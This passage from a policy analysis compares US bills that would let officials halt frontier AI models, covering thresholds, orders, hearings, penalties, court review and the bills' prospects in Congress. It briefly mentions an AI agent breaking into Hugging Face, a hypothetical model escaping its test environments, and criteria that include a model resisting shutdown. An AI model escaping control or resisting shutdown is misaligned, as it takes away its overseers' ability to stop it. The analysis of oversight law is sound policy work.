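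The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a later disaster, so a model that already had a material chance of causing a disaster in two years might qualify. The standard could be easier to meet than its name suggests, though a company would surely argue for a stricter reading.

The power covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Joe Biden's reporting order. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it, so a company that found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer operations might fall outside the law. A developer might also argue that a model isn't covered until its training passes the threshold. The government could answer that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes companies that have only started training.

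The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. Before issuing it, he would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem, but he could skip this step if he explained in writing why there wasn't time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

A provisional order would have to describe the dangerous activity, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. By contrast, the Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic in June gave no details of the security concern. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind anyone who knowingly worked with the company on the forbidden activity, which could include a cloud provider that rented chips to the company.

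The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but he could choose the hearing officer. The provisional order would end after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. He couldn't issue another one for the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

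To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional order was still in force. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years. These penalties would be much harder for a frontier developer to ignore than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

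### When a court could step in

Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on a claim that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. If he let the provisional order run for 45 days without issuing a final one, a judge might never decide whether he had good reason for it.

This would also make retaliation harder to fight. Anthropic's successful retaliation claim in California challenged what officials did, not the statute they used. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with the same complaint might have to wait for a final order before going to court. Judges are usually reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so they might still hear the case sooner.

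After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The halt would continue during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it.

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would protect a company much better against a president who wanted to punish it. But the model would keep running while lawyers prepared the case, and the government might not have the evidence yet.

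### The end of other emergency powers?

The FRONTIER Act would make its section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such an order unless it specifically mentioned section 8. A company could ask a court to block an order that broke this rule.

This would settle much of the legal argument over a halt. An order that followed the bill would have clear authorization from Congress, so the major questions doctrine would no longer be much of an obstacle. An order that relied on the DPA or the president's inherent power would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power, where the president acts against the will of Congress.

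A takeover would probably be unlawful too. The secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model, but the bill doesn't let him take the weights or run the company. A president who seized a project because it was about to cause a catastrophe would be limiting its development for the reason section 8 covers.

The president might avoid the restriction by giving another reason for acting. The June letter to Anthropic was officially about foreign military intelligence, and the president could still use export controls for that purpose. But the rule covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, so a judge might have to determine the White House's real reasons. The president could also still use the DPA to demand information, because requiring a report doesn't restrict a model.

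### Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act and MONITOR

After the midterms, Trahan began revising the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement. The July text would stop states from imposing new rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan published a summary on November 19 but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

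The revision would still let the government block dangerous models, as would two newer proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

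The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models, limit how fast a company's models improve. The office could require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in their research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the pace of improvement might give the government time to notice a danger early, while an emergency halt would come after the danger had appeared.

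In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get this power almost as soon as the bill became law.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a different bill that is also called the SAFE AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify AI models, and it would ban software designed to get around a model's safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because Warner's bill is mainly about testing, "SAFE AI Act" refers to the House draft in the rest of this comparison.

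Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and private verification organizations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. The company would have to get permission to release a model, whereas under an emergency order the government has to justify a halt. But the approval applies to releases, so a company could presumably keep training a model while it waited.

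### A kill switch and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

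The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. They would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which came just before the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might therefore not cover incidents like that one.

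A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. The government could break up companies that violated the law, and executives could spend decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

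The scope of the ban would depend largely on the definition of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the model down. Some existing models can already do the first two, so the ban might cover products that companies sell today if meeting one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet all of them, a company might not learn that the ban applied until it tried to shut the model down.

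Under the bill, Congress would decide in advance that all advanced development is too dangerous to continue without rules, so the president or a secretary wouldn't have to recognize an emergency. This would avoid halting one company while its rivals catch up, at least among American companies.

### Who could stop the training run?

Suppose the employee from the earlier example tells the White House that early versions of a model have escaped their test environments, while the company's managers want to keep training. Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the president would have to go through the commerce secretary, who could send a provisional order the same day. Escaping a developer's control is one of the dangers the bill lists, but the secretary would also have to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, which the managers would dispute.

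The order could cover saved versions of the model as well as the training run. If the company asked for a hearing on day 10 and the secretary took the full 30 days, he would decide on day 40 and then have five days to issue a final order. That order could keep the training stopped until about day 135 without a renewal. The company probably couldn't ask a judge to review the secretary's evidence until he issued the final order.

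The secretary might learn of a danger without the employee's warning, because the bill would make the largest developers hire a licensed verification organization that could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so these organizations would not be ready when the halt power took effect.

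The **AI Kill Switch Act** probably wouldn't help. The model is still in training, so the company isn't offering it to anyone and has earned nothing from it. The escape also happened during testing. Even after release, the company could say the model was new and had no revenue in the previous year, unless the department treated it as a new version of an existing product.

The **SAFE AI Act** would let the commerce secretary order a halt quickly, if "dangerous models" includes models still in training. Once the law was fully in effect, government evaluators inside the company might have noticed the escape themselves and could tell him whether the managers were right. For most of the first 18 months, though, he could have the power to stop the training run but no inspectors in place to judge whether he should.

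### What would the DPA Modernization Act change?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) could affect an order against an AI company, though it isn't an AI bill. It would extend the DPA, which is due to expire on December 11, until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April.

The bill would add a condition to Title I, the part of the DPA that covers priority orders and rationing. The president could use certain powers only to address a national emergency that he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this condition as limiting all of Title I.

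If that reading is right, the president would have to declare a national emergency before ordering an AI company to sell him access to a model or stop a training run. This wouldn't delay him much, because he can declare one in a day. He might also try to use one of the roughly 48 emergencies already in force, such as one over foreign hacking. The main effect would be that Congress could then use the National Emergencies Act's fast track to try to end the emergency.

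The text supports a narrower reading. The condition appears in the subsection on controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", which doesn't govern ordinary priority orders. An order to reserve a data center would concern a facility, and an order for access to a model would probably concern a service. On this reading, the president could issue either order without declaring an emergency, and the bill would do little to protect an AI company. Congress could settle the question by moving the condition to the subsection that grants the powers.

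On either reading, another change would let the president use Title I only when he thought it "necessary" for national defense, and no longer when he thought it merely "appropriate". A company could then argue that an order was useful but not necessary, though judges might still accept the president's word that he needed it.

The bill would strengthen the government's position in one respect, by letting agencies waive their own regulations to buy critical technologies faster under Title I. If AI counted as a critical technology, an agency might waive the rule that lets a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. A company told to retrain its model could still argue that the statute doesn't allow such an order.

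The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order to $100,000. The government couldn't use DPA money to buy shares that brought its total stake in a company to 15 percent or more. It could buy shares only if the company couldn't raise the money privately on reasonable terms, which would rule out most healthy AI developers.

### Too weak, too slow or too powerful?

Casar thinks slowing AI development isn't enough and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he was responding to a legislative outline published on November 30 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies, government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. His outline seems considerably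 stricter than Anthropic's October draft, which safety advocates criticized as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act has also disappointed people who want firm standards, since Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan's version has no binding federal standards. Its supporters see the lighter regulation as an advantage. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the bill focuses on companies with very large AI budgets, so smaller ones can build new technology without unnecessary red tape. That is a good argument about small companies, but it doesn't explain why the largest ones shouldn't have to meet a safety standard.

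All the bills that depend on new institutions would be slow to take effect. The SAFE AI Act's 18 months is a long time when one generation of models can fail a hacking test and the next can pass it every time. Beyer has said Congress must act swiftly but also "get it right", and he is still asking experts for comments. A reasonable compromise would be to put a few government evaluators inside the biggest companies now and write the detailed standards later.

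The opposite worry is that a president could abuse the halt powers. The commerce secretary works for the president, who could tell the secretary to stop a company that had criticized the White House. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and a hearing, and the secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. The public would see only final orders, with some redactions. Jacobs similarly promises "due process" in the SAFE AI Act. These protections would make an abusive order easier to expose, but it could still last 45 days.

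The Foundation for American Innovation, which objected to the administration's informal control over releases, has written favorably about the FRONTIER Act and its emergency power. These positions are consistent because a company can contest a written order with a time limit more easily than a phone call from the White House.

Trump opposes AI regulation mainly because he thinks it would slow American companies down, and he prefers voluntary commitments. Schiff replies that companies and countries are under pressure to move faster than their rivals, so a company that is careful on its own will fall behind. He wants oversight that doesn't weaken the country's ability to compete with China, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Rules that cover all American companies would solve this problem among them, but wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

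Amodei opposes a full pause for the same reason: he thinks it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Casar's answer implies that winning the race would be worthless if nobody could control the resulting AI. How much this objection matters depends on the bill. A 45-day halt of one model would use up a small part of an American lead of several months, but an indefinite pause could erase it.

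### What could pass?

Every bill that hasn't passed by January 3 dies with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Sanders already plans to do so. In early December the bills stood as follows:

| Bill | Status |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
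| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses in September |
| DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) | Approved by committee; no Senate version as of mid-August |

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He also suggested combining it with 11 other AI bills for a House vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Those 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

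Lieu thinks Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before January. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest leadership post. The new Democratic majorities will also help Trahan, Schiff and Jacobs, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some skeptical Republicans might join them. But Trump could veto anything they passed.

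The sponsors' best chance may be to attach an emergency power to a bill that Trump wants. Members of both parties are already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House support the idea. Those limits cover only what China can buy. A power to stop American companies from training AI models would be harder to add, because the committees that handle AI would want a say in it.

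The DPA's expiration offers another opportunity. If Congress extends the act for only a few months, members could use the time to negotiate. Trump would want to keep a law he uses so often, so Democrats could ask for a clear rule on whether the act allows a halt, a time limit, and court review in exchange for a longer extension.
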